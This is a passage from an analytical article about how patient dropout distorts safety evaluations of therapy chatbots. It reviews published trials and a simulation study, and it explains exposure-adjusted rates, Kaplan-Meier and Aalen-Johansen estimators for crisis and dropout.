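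The Woebot paper gives no results on adverse events, although nearly half of the students had moderately severe or severe depression at the start. Woebot automatically gave helpline numbers to users who mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened. The company removed identifying details from its usage data before sharing them, so the researchers could not tell whether the students who left the study had also stopped talking to Woebot.

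### Trials of generative agents

Generative agents write their own replies, so they can say things no psychologist has checked, and most let users type whatever they like. Researchers therefore have more potential harms to look for and more text to search.

Three trials give enough detail for a comparison with the two above:

- In 2025, Campellone, Flom and colleagues, in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, compared a generative version of Woebot with a scripted one. All of them worked for Woebot's maker when they ran the trial.
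- The developers of Limbic Care, a generative therapy app, compared it with a PDF workbook that contained the same exercises.
- Kuta (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a therapy app called ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT and with no treatment.

| Trial | Length | Randomised | No final data | How researchers learned of harm | Harm reported | Missing scores |
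|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | 2 weeks | 34 Woebot, 36 e-book | 9%, 31% | Not described | No results given | Filled in by multiple imputation |
| Tong and colleagues | 3 weeks | 140 chatbot, 145 waitlist | 27%, 9% | Participants could volunteer it | None | Mixed model |
| Campellone and colleagues | 2 weeks | 81 generative, 79 scripted | 10%, 8% | Monitored conversations and assessments | None serious or caused by the app | Descriptive figures only |
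| Limbic Care | 6 weeks | 322 app, 218 workbook | 17%, 17% | Asked everyone every week | 37% and 38% had some adverse event; none serious and caused by the treatment | Mixed model |
| Kuta | 3 weeks | 44 ChatMind, 60 ChatGPT, 43 untreated | 36%, 40%, 35% | Not described | None | Mixed model |

The figures for Campellone and colleagues are the shares of participants who did not answer an end-of-trial question about AI. The figures for Limbic Care omit 12 people in the workbook group whom the researchers excluded for using the app on their own initiative.

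In each of the three newer trials, the groups lost similar shares of their participants. For Woebot and Limbic Care, this fits the pattern that Jabir and colleagues found when the control group also had something to do. The similar dropout is mildly reassuring about the generative agents, which did not lose many more people than a script or a workbook did. But these shares don't show how many people stopped using the agents. Limbic Care's users opened the app an average of 2.9 times in the first week and only once in the sixth, yet 83% of them answered that week's survey. The researchers paid participants for answering the surveys but not for using the app.

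The mixed models and multiple imputation in the table both rely on the assumption that the recorded data can account for the difference between people who left and people who stayed. That assumption fails if participants left because they had suddenly got worse and nobody recorded it. In *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, a large Japanese trial of AI feedback in online therapy, half of the participants in the two therapy groups had already dropped out at the first session, and the researchers are unusually open that this may have biased their estimates.

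### One trial, two dropout rates

Kuta's trial has two sets of attrition figures that point in different directions.

| | ChatMind | ChatGPT | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed as dropouts | 66% | 47% | 44% |
| Did not complete the final survey | 36% | 40% | 35% |
| Completed all nine sessions | 39% | 62% | – |

The therapy app lost far more people than ChatGPT by the first count, but slightly fewer by the second. The paper doesn't define the first count, which may combine unfinished sessions with missing surveys. That can't fully explain the difference between the counts, because they also differ for the untreated group, which had no sessions to finish.

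The choice of figures matters for anyone who wants to use dropout as a warning sign. The first count suggests that people disliked something about ChatMind. Kuta offers some harmless explanations, such as the promo code required to access the app and the rigid format of its sessions. A reader who saw only the survey figures would have no reason to ask why people dropped out.

Another 38 people don't appear in either count. The trial enrolled 185 participants but analysed only 147, because these 38 did not complete the first questionnaire properly or on time. According to the abstract, the researchers had already assigned all 185 to groups by then, which would make the 38 part of the trial's attrition. But according to the methods section, the researchers assigned groups after the questionnaire, in which case the 38 never entered the trial.

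Weak evidence suggests that people who were struggling were more likely to drop out. Each additional point on a 20-point scale of how badly depression interferes with daily life was associated with 8% lower odds of completing the final survey, a result of borderline statistical significance. A five-point difference would correspond to odds about a third lower. Scores on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about depression symptoms, did not predict dropout.

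### Reading the conversations for signs of danger

Researchers who test a generative agent can look for danger in what users write. In the trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either got access to the chatbot or joined a waitlist. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that researchers checked the conversations against good therapeutic practice. According to a summary by C4TBH, a research centre at Dartmouth, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected 13 inappropriate responses from the chatbot.

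Having staff read conversations is much better than waiting for complaints, and it may have protected some participants. But, like a crisis count, it misses anyone who has stopped writing. The waitlist participants had no conversations to read, so there is no way to tell whether 15 such crises is more or fewer than would have occurred without Therabot. C4TBH's summary doesn't break attrition down by group.

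People were also standing by during the trial to correct the chatbot, so a company that released it without them could not rely on the trial's safety record.

The two versions of Woebot can be compared because software scanned what users in both groups typed for signs that they might harm themselves or someone else. It flagged nothing for 75% of the people using the generative version and 83% of those using the scripted one. Campellone and colleagues describe the two groups as consistent.

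Adjusting for the number of exchanges makes the difference somewhat larger. Users of the generative version averaged 267 exchanges, and users of the scripted version averaged 342. The published table is inconsistent about how many users had two flagged messages, but it implies 19 to 25 flags for the generative version and 14 for the scripted one. That is roughly 9 to 12 flags per 10,000 exchanges, compared with 5.

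This gap is weak evidence of harm, since a few users could account for it. People may also type more to a generative agent, and tapping a button in a scripted conversation can't trigger the scanner. But an evaluator who compared only the percentages of users would have missed the gap.

### Asking everyone every week

In the Limbic Care trial, researchers asked every participant each week whether they had experienced any new adverse event, physical or mental, whatever the cause. They gave falling over and stress at work as examples. About 37% of app users and 38% of workbook users reported at least one event over the six weeks, but many such events have nothing to do with treatment.

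App users reported 190 events, or about one for every ten people per week. At the same rate, the 147 people in Kuta's trial would have had more than 40 adverse events in three weeks, but the paper reports none. Its participants were probably healthier, since the trial did not require them to have symptoms, but at least one of them almost certainly had an illness, injury or crisis in that time. The researchers most likely missed events because of how they collected reports, or because they did not ask about them at all.

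Asking about everything picks up a lot of irrelevant events, but it allows a fair comparison. If the app had been making people worse, its users should have reported more events than the workbook users, whether or not they blamed the app, but they reported slightly fewer.

The comparison still depends on participants answering the weekly survey. On average, about 15% missed it each week, and the question covered only the past week, so a participant who missed a survey because of a crisis might never have been asked about the crisis.

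The researchers also removed nine people from the analysis of symptoms because their scores had changed by an extreme amount. Removing outliers is a common way to keep careless answers from distorting an average, but in a safety evaluation the outliers may be the patients who matter most. Depression scores in the app group fell by about three points on average. Judging by the published spread, the cut-off would have excluded anyone whose score rose by about 10 points or more, while a score had to fall by about 16 points to be excluded. The nine may have improved or worsened, and a safety report should include the direction of each change.

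All three newer trials also excluded some of the people at greatest risk. Limbic Care's developers excluded anyone who said they were at risk of self-harm, Campellone and colleagues people with a suicide plan or a recent attempt, and Kuta people in psychiatric treatment. These are sensible precautions, but companies can't apply the results to the general public, who can download a chatbot without being screened.

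### When researchers know why people left

A few trials give reasons for attrition. In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a 30-day pilot study of an agent that teaches mindfulness, 3 of 45 students dropped out for personal or scheduling reasons. Two had been using a comparison chatbot and one had been using the generative agent. The main analysis excluded all three, which is unlikely to matter much with so few dropouts.

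*Deprexis for Veteran Depression*, a pilot study without a control group, lost 4 of 19 participants and states that nobody stopped because of concerns about safety or tolerability. Tong and colleagues could not make such a statement, which is much more informative than a report of no adverse events because it refers directly to the people who left. It still relies on those people being honest about why they left, and "personal reasons" can cover almost anything, including feeling too depressed to continue.

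Reasons for dropout get harder to collect as trials get longer and larger. Jabir and colleagues found average attrition of 18% in trials of up to eight weeks and 27% in longer ones. Longer trials of generative agents are now appearing. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a 12-week trial that compared an agent with group therapy for students. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes one that followed new and expectant mothers for a year and found no benefit. Trials this long can detect harm that builds up slowly, but only in participants the researchers can still reach.

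### What reporting standards and regulators ask for

Under CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, researchers should state how many participants each group lost after randomisation, and why. Under its extension on harms, first published in 2004, they should also state how many participants in each group withdrew because of harm and how they collected information about harms.

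These standards can't make up for information that nobody collected. Tong and colleagues published a CONSORT flow diagram and checklist, and analysed their attrition more thoroughly than many researchers do, but they still could not say why 51 people had left. Before the first participant leaves, researchers need a plan for asking people why they dropped out.

Like Steenstra and Bickmore, some psychotherapy researchers count dropout as a negative effect. Dülsen and Baumeister (2024), in *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents*, use a list that also includes worsening symptoms, new symptoms, adverse events and a lack of response to treatment. By this standard, the 12 dropouts during first conversations with Tong's chatbot would count as negative effects, even though the trial reported no adverse events. That may overstate the harm the chatbot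 caused, but it would keep the dropouts in the safety results, where readers could ask about them.

Dülsen and Baumeister also note that trials and reviews rarely report negative effects. The same gap exists for newer chatbots. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers that identified 22 types of harm from chatbots built on language models. The reviewers could not establish how often several of the best-known problems occur or how they affect users.

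Drug regulators treat discontinuation as safety information. ICH E3, the international guideline for reporting drug trials, requires companies to account for patients who stopped early and to describe any adverse events that made them stop, even if those events were not serious. A patient who stops taking an antidepressant because of nausea therefore appears in the safety results.

Chatbot makers often face no such requirement. In the United States, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to treat an illness, so a general-purpose chatbot can fall outside the rules even if many people use it for therapy. The Food and Drug Administration had reviewed neither version of Woebot in the trial by Campellone and colleagues, but the company treated both as investigational devices and monitored adverse events accordingly. For the ChatGPT group in Kuta's trial, the researchers relied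 on OpenAI's built-in safety systems.

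## Comparing agents whose patients leave at different rates

Different dropout rates can distort totals of adverse outcomes as well as crisis counts. This may have happened in the main results of Steenstra and colleagues' simulation, which rank five conditions by adverse outcomes over four weekly sessions.

### The four-session totals

Steenstra and colleagues left the harmful agent out of this ranking because it lost all its patients after session 1. For the other five conditions, they added up each patient's adverse outcomes over however many sessions took place and compared the totals using Poisson regression. The paper describes no adjustment for the number of sessions, so a patient who left after session 1 contributed one week of adverse outcomes, compared with four weeks for a patient who stayed to the end.

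| Condition | Adverse outcomes, all sessions | Patients who had not dropped out after session 1 | Adverse outcomes in the first week | First week, without dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Basic | 217 | 13 | 142 | 125 |
| Gemini MI | 262 | 18 | 144 | 132 |
| Character.AI | 268 | 17 | 143 | 130 |
| ChatGPT MI | 362 | 22 | 160 | 152 |
| Booklet | 489 | 28 | 132 | 130 |

Only the first column of numbers is published. The others come from the reconstructed session-1 counts, and the first-week totals are approximate.

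The published totals of adverse outcomes follow almost the same order as the number of patients who stayed beyond the first week. Only Gemini MI and Character.AI swap places, and they differ by one patient and six adverse outcomes. Steenstra and colleagues, however, interpret the totals as a "safety hierarchy", with ChatGPT Basic as the safest model and the booklet as significantly worse than every agent.

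In the first week, when every condition had 30 patients, the totals were much closer together, and none of the differences between the five conditions was statistically significant. The booklet had the fewest adverse outcomes that week but the most over the whole course. After the first week, the booklet had more than twice as many patients remaining as ChatGPT Basic, and about 357 of its 489 adverse outcomes came in that period, compared with about 75 of ChatGPT Basic's 217.

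ChatGPT MI differs from ChatGPT Basic only in its instructions, yet its patients had 67% more adverse outcomes. Steenstra and colleagues suggest that playing a therapist may have weakened the model's usual safeguards. However, 69% more patients stayed with ChatGPT MI than with ChatGPT Basic after the first week (22 compared with 13), so the difference in adverse outcomes may be due to attendance.

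The totals therefore don't measure risk. The five conditions may still differ in safety, and the booklet may be worse than the agents, since its readers' recovery scores fell over the four weeks.

### Dropout adds one event and prevents others

The totals count dropout as an adverse outcome, so each departure adds one event, but it also removes the chance of later ones. Across the five conditions, patients had 1,598 adverse outcomes in 339 sessions and the weeks that followed them, or about 4.7 per patient per week. At that rate, a patient who leaves after session 1 instead of staying to the end removes about 14 later events from the total.

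Dropout therefore raises an agent's total in the first week and lowers it over the whole course. The booklet's small lead in the first week seems to come from its low dropout, since only two of its readers dropped out, compared with 8 to 17 patients in the other conditions. Excluding dropouts, the booklet has about as many adverse outcomes as Character.AI and Gemini MI, and slightly more than ChatGPT Basic.

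Excluding dropout from the four-week totals would remove the one event that each departure adds, but the totals would still not be comparable because they would lack the weeks after each departure.

### Equal dropout at the end can hide different timing

Steenstra and colleagues found no significant differences in dropout between the five conditions over the full four weeks. Attrition could still explain the different totals, because this comparison covers only how many patients left, and the totals also depend on when they left.

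Suppose agents F and G each treat 30 patients and each lose 20 of them.

| | Dropouts after sessions 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Patients attending sessions 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Sessions in total | Adverse outcomes at 4.7 per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent F | 17, 1, 1, 1 | 30, 13, 12, 11 | 66 | 310 |
| Agent G | 2, 3, 5, 10 | 30, 28, 25, 20 | 103 | 484 |

The agents have the same dropout rate and the same weekly risk, but G has 56% more adverse outcomes. Half of G's dropouts, ten patients, leave after the last planned session, so their leaving doesn't shorten their exposure. They still count as much in the dropout comparison as ten patients who leave in the first week.

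The booklet probably resembled agent G. Its final dropout count did not differ significantly from that of ChatGPT Basic, which had already lost 17 patients after session 1. At least eight booklet readers must therefore have dropped out, six or more of them after the first week.

### Why the remaining patients are no longer comparable

The patients who stay with one agent may differ from those who stay with another, which adds to the problem of unequal exposure.

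In a trial, random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, apart from chance differences. In their simulation, Steenstra and colleagues gave every condition the same 30 patients. The simulated patients filled in a questionnaire about recovery before session 1, and the groups' average scores were almost identical.

After the first session, which patients remain in each group depends partly on the agent. If an evaluator compares only those patients, the initial assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike.

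This can make one of two equally effective agents look better. Suppose agents H and J each treat 100 people with depression. Half of each group starts with a PHQ-9 score of 10 and half with a score of 20. Both agents lower everyone's score by four points, and people who leave keep the improvement. The only difference is that H drives away most of the severely depressed patients.

| | Final score | Completers with agent H | Completers with agent J |
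|---|---|---|---|
| Milder depression (50 patients) | 6 | 40 | 40 |
| Severe depression (50 patients) | 16 | 10 | 40 |
| Average final score among completers | | 8 | 11 |
| Average final score among all 100 patients | | 11 | 11 |

Among completers, H appears three points better. Even if J lowered everyone's score by two more points than H did, J's completers would average 9, and J would still look worse than H.

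Comparing each patient's improvement since the start would solve the problem in this example, since everyone improved by the same amount. But it doesn't help if patients leave because they are not improving, as many patients in human therapy seem to do. Suppose both agents improve half their patients by eight points and do nothing for the others. If 40 of the 50 unimproved patients leave agent H and nobody leaves agent J, H's completers will have improved by 6.7 points on average and J's by only 4.

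Evaluators can partly check whether dropout has left the agents with different kinds of patients. Steenstra and colleagues know each simulated patient's type of alcohol dependence, readiness to change and psychological scores, so they could list which patients each agent still had before each session. If ChatGPT Basic had lost its Chronic Severe patients and the booklet had kept them, readers would know not to compare the two averages. But similar lists would not prove that the groups were similar, because patients of the same type can leave or stay for reasons the lists don't show.

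Researchers who study real people often test whether dropout differed between groups. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment on persuasion and sycophancy in voice agents, lost 186 of 870 participants before the end, 168 of them before the main outcome was measured. Exclusions brought the overall loss to 29%. The test for a difference between its four groups gave p = 0.064, which the paper treats as evidence that dropout was unrelated to the condition.

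A p-value just above 0.05 is weak support for that conclusion. If the four groups were about the same size, it would be consistent with a gap of around 11 percentage points between the highest and lowest attrition rates. The paper's better argument is that at least 92 of the people who left had never had a conversation with the agent, so they can't have left because of anything it said.

Two agents with identical attrition rates could still differ in how much harm they do. Each could lose a fifth of its users, one because it upset the most depressed of them and the other because its users were busy.

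### Alliance scores and recovery trends

Once patients start to leave, selection among those who remain affects any average that evaluators calculate. Alliance scores are an example, since patients who dislike an agent are likely to give it low scores and then quit.

Suppose 15 of an agent's 30 patients score their alliance with it at 180 points and the other 15 at 120, for an average of 150. If 12 of the dissatisfied patients drop out and the remaining patients' scores don't change, the average after the next session will rise to 170. For comparison, Character.AI led Gemini MI by about 18 points after session 1 in the simulation. That lead can't be due to dropout, because patients rated the session before they decided whether to leave treatment. But Steenstra and colleagues built a dashboard that plots alliance from session to session, and a line on it might rise only because dissatisfied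 patients had left.

The recovery trends are harder to interpret. Scores improved significantly from session to session with ChatGPT Basic and Gemini MI, showed no clear trend with ChatGPT MI and Character.AI, and fell significantly with the booklet. Patients who left after session 1 had only one score, so the trends are based on at most 13 patients for ChatGPT Basic and at most 28 for the booklet.

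The 13 patients who remained were probably more hopeful and motivated than the original 30, since hopelessness and low motivation predict dropout in the simulation. Patients who would have quit ChatGPT Basic often stayed with the booklet, and their scores could have lowered the booklet's average trend.

Still, the readers who stayed with the booklet seem to have got worse on average, so its decline is not just an effect of who stayed. Early selection also affected the booklet's trend less than it affected any of the others, because almost everyone came back for session 2. The simulation can't show whether the 17 patients who left ChatGPT Basic would have got worse too, since it stopped simulating them when they left.

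### Counting events per session

The simplest way to correct for unequal exposure is to divide the number of events by the number of sessions attended, or by the number of weeks during which the evaluator followed the patients. Poisson regression can do this with one additional term:

log(expected events) = log(exposure) + a + b

Here a is the logarithm of the event rate for a reference agent, and b is the difference in log rate between the compared agent and the reference. The compared agent's rate is e^b times the reference agent's rate. With the exposure term, called an offset, the expected number of events doubles when a patient is observed for twice as long. Without it, the model compares total events per patient, whether the patient was observed for one week or four.

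Steenstra and colleagues did not publish the number of sessions for each condition, so the estimate below is rough. It assumes that each condition kept the same share of its remaining patients after every session as after the first, and it ignores the few suicides in the first week.

| Condition | Share staying after session 1 | Estimated sessions | Adverse outcomes, all sessions | Adverse outcomes per session |
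|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Basic | 43% | 51 | 217 | 4.2 |
| Gemini MI | 60% | 65 | 262 | 4.0 |
| Character.AI | 57% | 62 | 268 | 4.3 |
| ChatGPT MI | 73% | 80 | 362 | 4.5 |
| Booklet | 93% | 109 | 489 | 4.5 |

By this estimate, most of the ranking disappears. ChatGPT MI's total is 67% higher than ChatGPT Basic's, but its rate is about 7% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

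The estimate probably understates the booklet's rate of adverse outcomes. It gives a total of 367 sessions, but only 339 took place, so patients must have left faster in later weeks than in the first. Many of the 28 excess sessions may be the booklet's, since many of its readers must have left later for its dropout count to be similar to the others. If all 28 were the booklet's, its rate would be about 6.1 adverse outcomes per session, well above the agents' rates. Steenstra and colleagues have released the simulation's code and data, so anyone could count the sessions exactly.

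Adjusting for exposure can also widen a gap. Character.AI had 13 psychological decompensation crises and ChatGPT MI had 12, but their estimated rates were about 21 and 15 per 100 sessions. Character.AI and the booklet each had four suicides, but Character.AI's occurred in far fewer sessions. These differences are uncertain because there were so few events, but they suggest that Character.AI's relatively low total of adverse outcomes is no reason to consider it safe.

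Some behaviors should be compared per crisis rather than per session. ChatGPT MI asked patients about immediate danger significantly more often than ChatGPT Basic did, but the evaluators checked for this only after detecting a crisis. An agent with more crises therefore has more chances to ask, so it would be fairer to compare the share of crises in which each agent asked.

Dividing by sessions would also do nothing for the harmful agent's misleadingly low crisis count, because all six conditions had 30 first sessions.

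### The same problem in cancer trials

Drug researchers face a version of this problem in which the better treatment looks more dangerous. *Literature-based meta-analysis of adverse events accounting for heterogeneous follow-up duration* (Kawaguchi and Hattori, 2026) discusses the cancer drug bevacizumab. In an earlier review of 17 trials with 12,917 patients, people who received the drug were 3.28 times as likely to have a stroke or another cerebrovascular event as people in the control groups.

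Several of these trials stopped recording adverse events soon after a patient's cancer progressed. If bevacizumab delayed progression, patients who received it were observed for longer, which left more time for a stroke to be recorded. In one trial of women with endometrial cancer, the median time to progression or death was 12.4 months with bevacizumab and 8.4 months without it, and follow-up of adverse events ended a month after progression. Two of the 247 women on bevacizumab had a cerebrovascular event, compared with one of the 233 in the control group.

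Kawaguchi and Hattori conclude that it is unclear what the combined figure of 3.28 measures. Longer follow-up probably does not account for all of it, since a difference like the one in the endometrial trial would make the follow-up less than one and a half times as long. But longer follow-up could make a real risk look larger than it is. The risks of an agent that keeps its patients in treatment could be exaggerated in the same way as those of bevacizumab.

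### When rates mislead

A rate per session is fair only if a session carries about the same risk whenever it takes place and whoever attends it.

Risk often changes during treatment. Suppose patients have eight adverse outcomes in their first week, four in the second, and two in each of the third and fourth, whichever agent they use. An agent that loses everyone after the first week averages eight per week, while an agent that keeps everyone for all four weeks averages four. The first agent looks twice as dangerous, although the risk each week is the same with both. Evaluators can avoid this error by comparing agents within the same week, or by adding the week to the regression model. If risk rose over time, as it might when harm builds up slowly, the error would make the agent that lost its patients early look safer.

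Correcting for dropout is harder when patients leave because of their risk. In the earlier example, agent C lost its vulnerable patients soonest, so its crisis rate fell from 0.20 per session to 0.11 and averaged 0.16 over the whole course. An agent that started with the same patients and kept them all would have a rate of 0.20 throughout. Comparing the two agents week by week doesn't solve this, because C would still look safer in every week after the first.

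If evaluators have measured what puts patients at high risk, they can compare high-risk patients across agents. In this example, that comparison would show that the agents are equally safe, but only while each agent still has high-risk patients. The comparison also fails when patients leave because of something the evaluator did not record. Kawaguchi and Hattori encounter the same difficulty with cancer patients. Their simpler method assumes that the length of follow-up is unrelated to when an adverse event would occur, which they acknowledge "may be questionable". They also offer a second method that allows for a link.

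Dropout can also leave behind patients who are harder to help. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical triage chatbots, which advise people on how urgently they need care, with simulated users who could leave before the limit of ten turns. Users left mainly when they were satisfied and had no more questions, so the users who remained in later turns were more often ones the chatbot had not yet helped. An error rate based on those turns could make a chatbot that quickly satisfies easy cases look worse than one that keeps everyone talking.

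A conversation in *SIM-UT* could also end because the chatbot referred the patient to a clinician. A correct referral shortens exposure for a good reason. If two chatbots each make one mistake, but one has half as many turns because it refers patients promptly, its error rate per turn will be twice as high. An evaluator would need to know why each conversation ended before treating the higher rate as a sign of danger.

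## Analysing dropout as an event that competes with crisis

A crisis rate per session corrects for short exposure, but it doesn't show what share of an agent's patients had a crisis, or how many left before they could have one. Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying the time until an event, can show both. The name comes from studies of death, but the event can be anything that happens at a known time, such as a patient's first crisis or last session.

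### Hazards and censoring

Suppose an evaluator plans four sessions per patient and wants to know when patients first voice a crisis. Anna voices one in session 2, so her time is two sessions and ends with an event. Ben attends all four sessions without voicing one. He may still do so later, so statisticians call his time "censored" at four sessions. Clara leaves for good after session 1 without voicing a crisis. The evaluator can treat her time as censored too, or count her departure as a separate event, and this choice can reverse the ranking of two agents.

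A patient is at risk in a session if she attends it and has not voiced a crisis before. The hazard of a crisis is the share of those patients who voice their first crisis in that session:

h(t) = d(t) / n(t)

Here d(t) is the number of first crises in session t, and n(t) is the number of patients at risk. If 50 patients are at risk and 5 of them voice a crisis, the hazard is 0.10. If the data record exact dates instead of sessions, the hazard becomes a rate at each moment.

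### The Kaplan-Meier estimator

To get through three sessions without a crisis, a patient has to get through the first, then the second, then the third. The Kaplan-Meier estimator multiplies the chances:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

S(t) is the estimated probability of having had no crisis by the end of session t, so 1 − S(t) is the probability of having had one. With a hazard of 0.10 in each of four sessions, S(4) is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the probability of a crisis is about 0.34.

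Censored patients count as at risk until their last session and are then excluded from the calculation. Using this estimator means assuming that they would have gone on to have crises at the same rate as the patients who remained. That is reasonable for someone who joined a study late and was still taking part when it closed, but much less so for Clara, who may have left because the agent had made her feel worse.

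*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that researchers who censor all competing events have interpreted the result as the probability of the event they are studying in an ideal world where the competing events don't exist. On that interpretation, if the evaluator censors Clara, the result estimates the probability of crisis in a world where no patient drops out.

### Giving dropout its own curve

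The alternative is to treat dropout as a competing event, meaning one that prevents another event from happening or from being recorded. Death competes with most other events, but a competing event can also be a good outcome. *Evaluating mortality in intensive care units* treats discharge alive as an event that competes with dying in the unit. *Healthy Live Births Should be Considered as Competing Events* (2024) argues that a healthy birth competes with the complications of pregnancy. Dropout competes with the patient telling the agent about a crisis, whether she leaves in despair or because she feels better.

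Each kind of event then has its own hazard, which statisticians call a cause-specific hazard:

h₁(t) = first crises in session t / patients at risk

h₂(t) = patients who leave after session t without having voiced a crisis / patients at risk

The probability of having had neither event, written G(t) here, falls with both hazards:

G(t) = (1 − h₁(1) − h₂(1)) × … × (1 − h₁(t) − h₂(t))

The Aalen-Johansen estimator uses this to calculate the cumulative incidence of crisis, which is the share of all patients who have had a first recorded crisis by session t:

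F₁(t) = G(0) × h₁(1) + G(1) × h₁(2) + … + G(t − 1) × h₁(t)

Each term is the probability of reaching a session without a crisis or dropout, multiplied by the hazard of a crisis in that session. G(0) is 1 because everyone starts treatment. Replacing h₁ with h₂ gives F₂(t), the share of patients who have left without a recorded crisis. The two shares and G(t) always add up to 1.

Kaplan-Meier estimates of the share of patients who have a crisis and the share who leave can total more than 100%, because each estimates what would happen if the other event never occurred. For an agent that loses most of its patients, the total can exceed 150%.

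### The same two agents, analysed three ways

The earlier example shows how much the choice of method matters, since the more dangerous agent, A, had about 25 expected crises and the safer agent, B, had about 37. A's patients have a 20% chance of a crisis in each session and B's have a 10% chance. After each of the first three sessions, 80% of A's remaining patients leave, compared with 5% of B's.

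In A's first session, 20% of patients voice a crisis. Of the other 80%, four fifths then leave, which is 64% of the original group. Only 16% reach session 2 without either event, and the same proportions apply again. The cumulative incidence of crisis is therefore:

0.20 + 0.16 × 0.20 + 0.16² × 0.20 + 0.16³ × 0.20 = 0.238

For B, 10% voice a crisis in the first session, 4.5% leave without one, and 85.5% carry on.

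| By the end of | A: first crisis | A: left without a crisis | B: first crisis | B: left without a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 20.0% | 64.0% | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| Session 2 | 23.2% | 74.2% | 18.6% | 8.3% |
| Session 3 | 23.7% | 75.9% | 25.9% | 11.6% |
| Session 4 | 23.8% | 75.9% | 32.1% | 11.6% |

For each session, the columns for leaving include departures between that session and the next. They stop growing after session 3 because there is no fifth session to miss.

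The next table compares the four-session results with the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which treats everyone who leaves as censored.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| First crisis observed (Aalen-Johansen) | 24% | 32% |
| Left without a crisis (Aalen-Johansen) | 76% | 12% |
| Either event | 99.7% | 44% |
| First crisis, leavers censored (one minus Kaplan-Meier) | 59% | 34% |

The Aalen-Johansen figures correctly describe what the evaluator observed, but they make A, the more dangerous agent, look safer. A's patients voiced fewer crises to it because most of them had dropped out.

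An evaluator who publishes the crisis curve therefore has to publish the dropout curve next to it. Otherwise, readers may assume that the 76% of A's patients who had no recorded crisis were well. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* warns against this reading, because the people without the event of interest include those who had the competing event first. On average, fewer than one of A's 100 patients finished treatment without a crisis, compared with 56 of B's.

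Reporting the same two figures would have exposed the harmful agent in the simulation by Steenstra and colleagues. One of its 30 patients had a self-harm crisis, a cumulative incidence of about 3%, and the other 29 (97%) ended treatment without voicing one. Calculating these figures for the other agents would require knowing how many patients had a crisis, since one patient can have several.

### What Kaplan-Meier can and cannot rescue

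The Kaplan-Meier estimate ranks the two agents correctly. It also correctly estimates that 59% of A's patients would have had a crisis if all of them had stayed for four sessions. But the estimate is correct only because the example assumes that the patients who left were no different from those who stayed.

That assumption fails for Agent C from the earlier example. Half its patients have a 30% chance of a crisis per session and the other half have a 10% chance, and the more vulnerable half leave much faster. If nobody left, 55% of C's patients would have a crisis within four sessions. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is only 46%, because the hazards for later sessions are estimated mostly from the less vulnerable patients. If the less vulnerable patients left first, the estimate would be too high.

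The estimate also depends on patients staying. If an evaluator gives agent A 100 patients, only about 16 are still in treatment and without a crisis at session 2, and about three at session 3. In two out of three such evaluations, none would be left by session 4, so there would be no hazard to calculate. With Steenstra and colleagues' harmful agent, the estimate would stop at 3% after session 1.

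The phrase "if nobody left" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify what would keep patients in treatment. Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, discuss survival in an imaginary world without deaths from lung cancer. If a new chemotherapy prevented those deaths, deaths from other causes might stay the same. If everyone stopped smoking, deaths from heart disease would fall too. An evaluator could likewise keep A's patients in treatment by paying them or by making the agent kinder, and the number of crises would probably be very different depending on the method.

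Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, name the two questions. A "total effect" is the effect of a treatment on an outcome when people who have the competing event count as not having the outcome. By this measure, A reduces crises compared with B, partly by driving patients away. A "controlled direct effect" is the effect if the competing event could be prevented for everyone, which is what Kaplan-Meier tries to estimate here. They stress that choosing between such effects is part of deciding what to ask. The evaluator has to make that choice, because adjusting the data cannot settle it.

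Neither the Aalen-Johansen nor the Kaplan-Meier estimate counts crises that happen after a patient leaves. Suppose an evaluator could follow all of A's patients for four weeks, including those who left. If getting away from the agent lowered the weekly chance of a first crisis to 5% among those who left, about 34% of all A's patients would have a crisis within the four weeks. If they left in despair and their weekly chance rose to 40%, the share would be 81%. The session records would be the same in both cases, so neither estimate would change.

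### Comparing hazards instead of curves

The crisis hazard is 0.20 for A and 0.10 for B in every session, so a patient who hasn't dropped out is twice as likely to have a crisis in a session with A. Koller and colleagues recommend cause-specific hazards for questions about causes and cumulative incidence for predicting patients' outcomes. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent is provoking crises should therefore start with the hazard. A clinic deciding how many staff to keep on call for crises during sessions needs the cumulative incidence.

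Cumulative incidence is a poor guide to causes because each event's curve depends on the hazards of both events. Koller and colleagues describe a hypothetical trial in which a treatment halves the hazard of one kind of death and leaves the other unchanged. With the hazards they chose, the share of patients who eventually die of the second cause rises from 33% to 50% because more people live long enough to die of it. An agent that prevented crises could likewise appear to increase the number of patients who drop out without one.

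Like a crisis rate per session, though, the hazard falls if the most vulnerable patients leave first.

Researchers who want to relate cumulative incidence to patient characteristics often use a regression model by Fine and Gray. As *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate* explains, they developed it because something that raises the hazard of an event doesn't always raise its probability. Agents A and B are an example, since A has the higher hazard but the lower probability of a recorded crisis. The model works with a "subdistribution hazard":

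subdistribution hazard = first crises in session t / all patients who have not had a recorded crisis, including those who left

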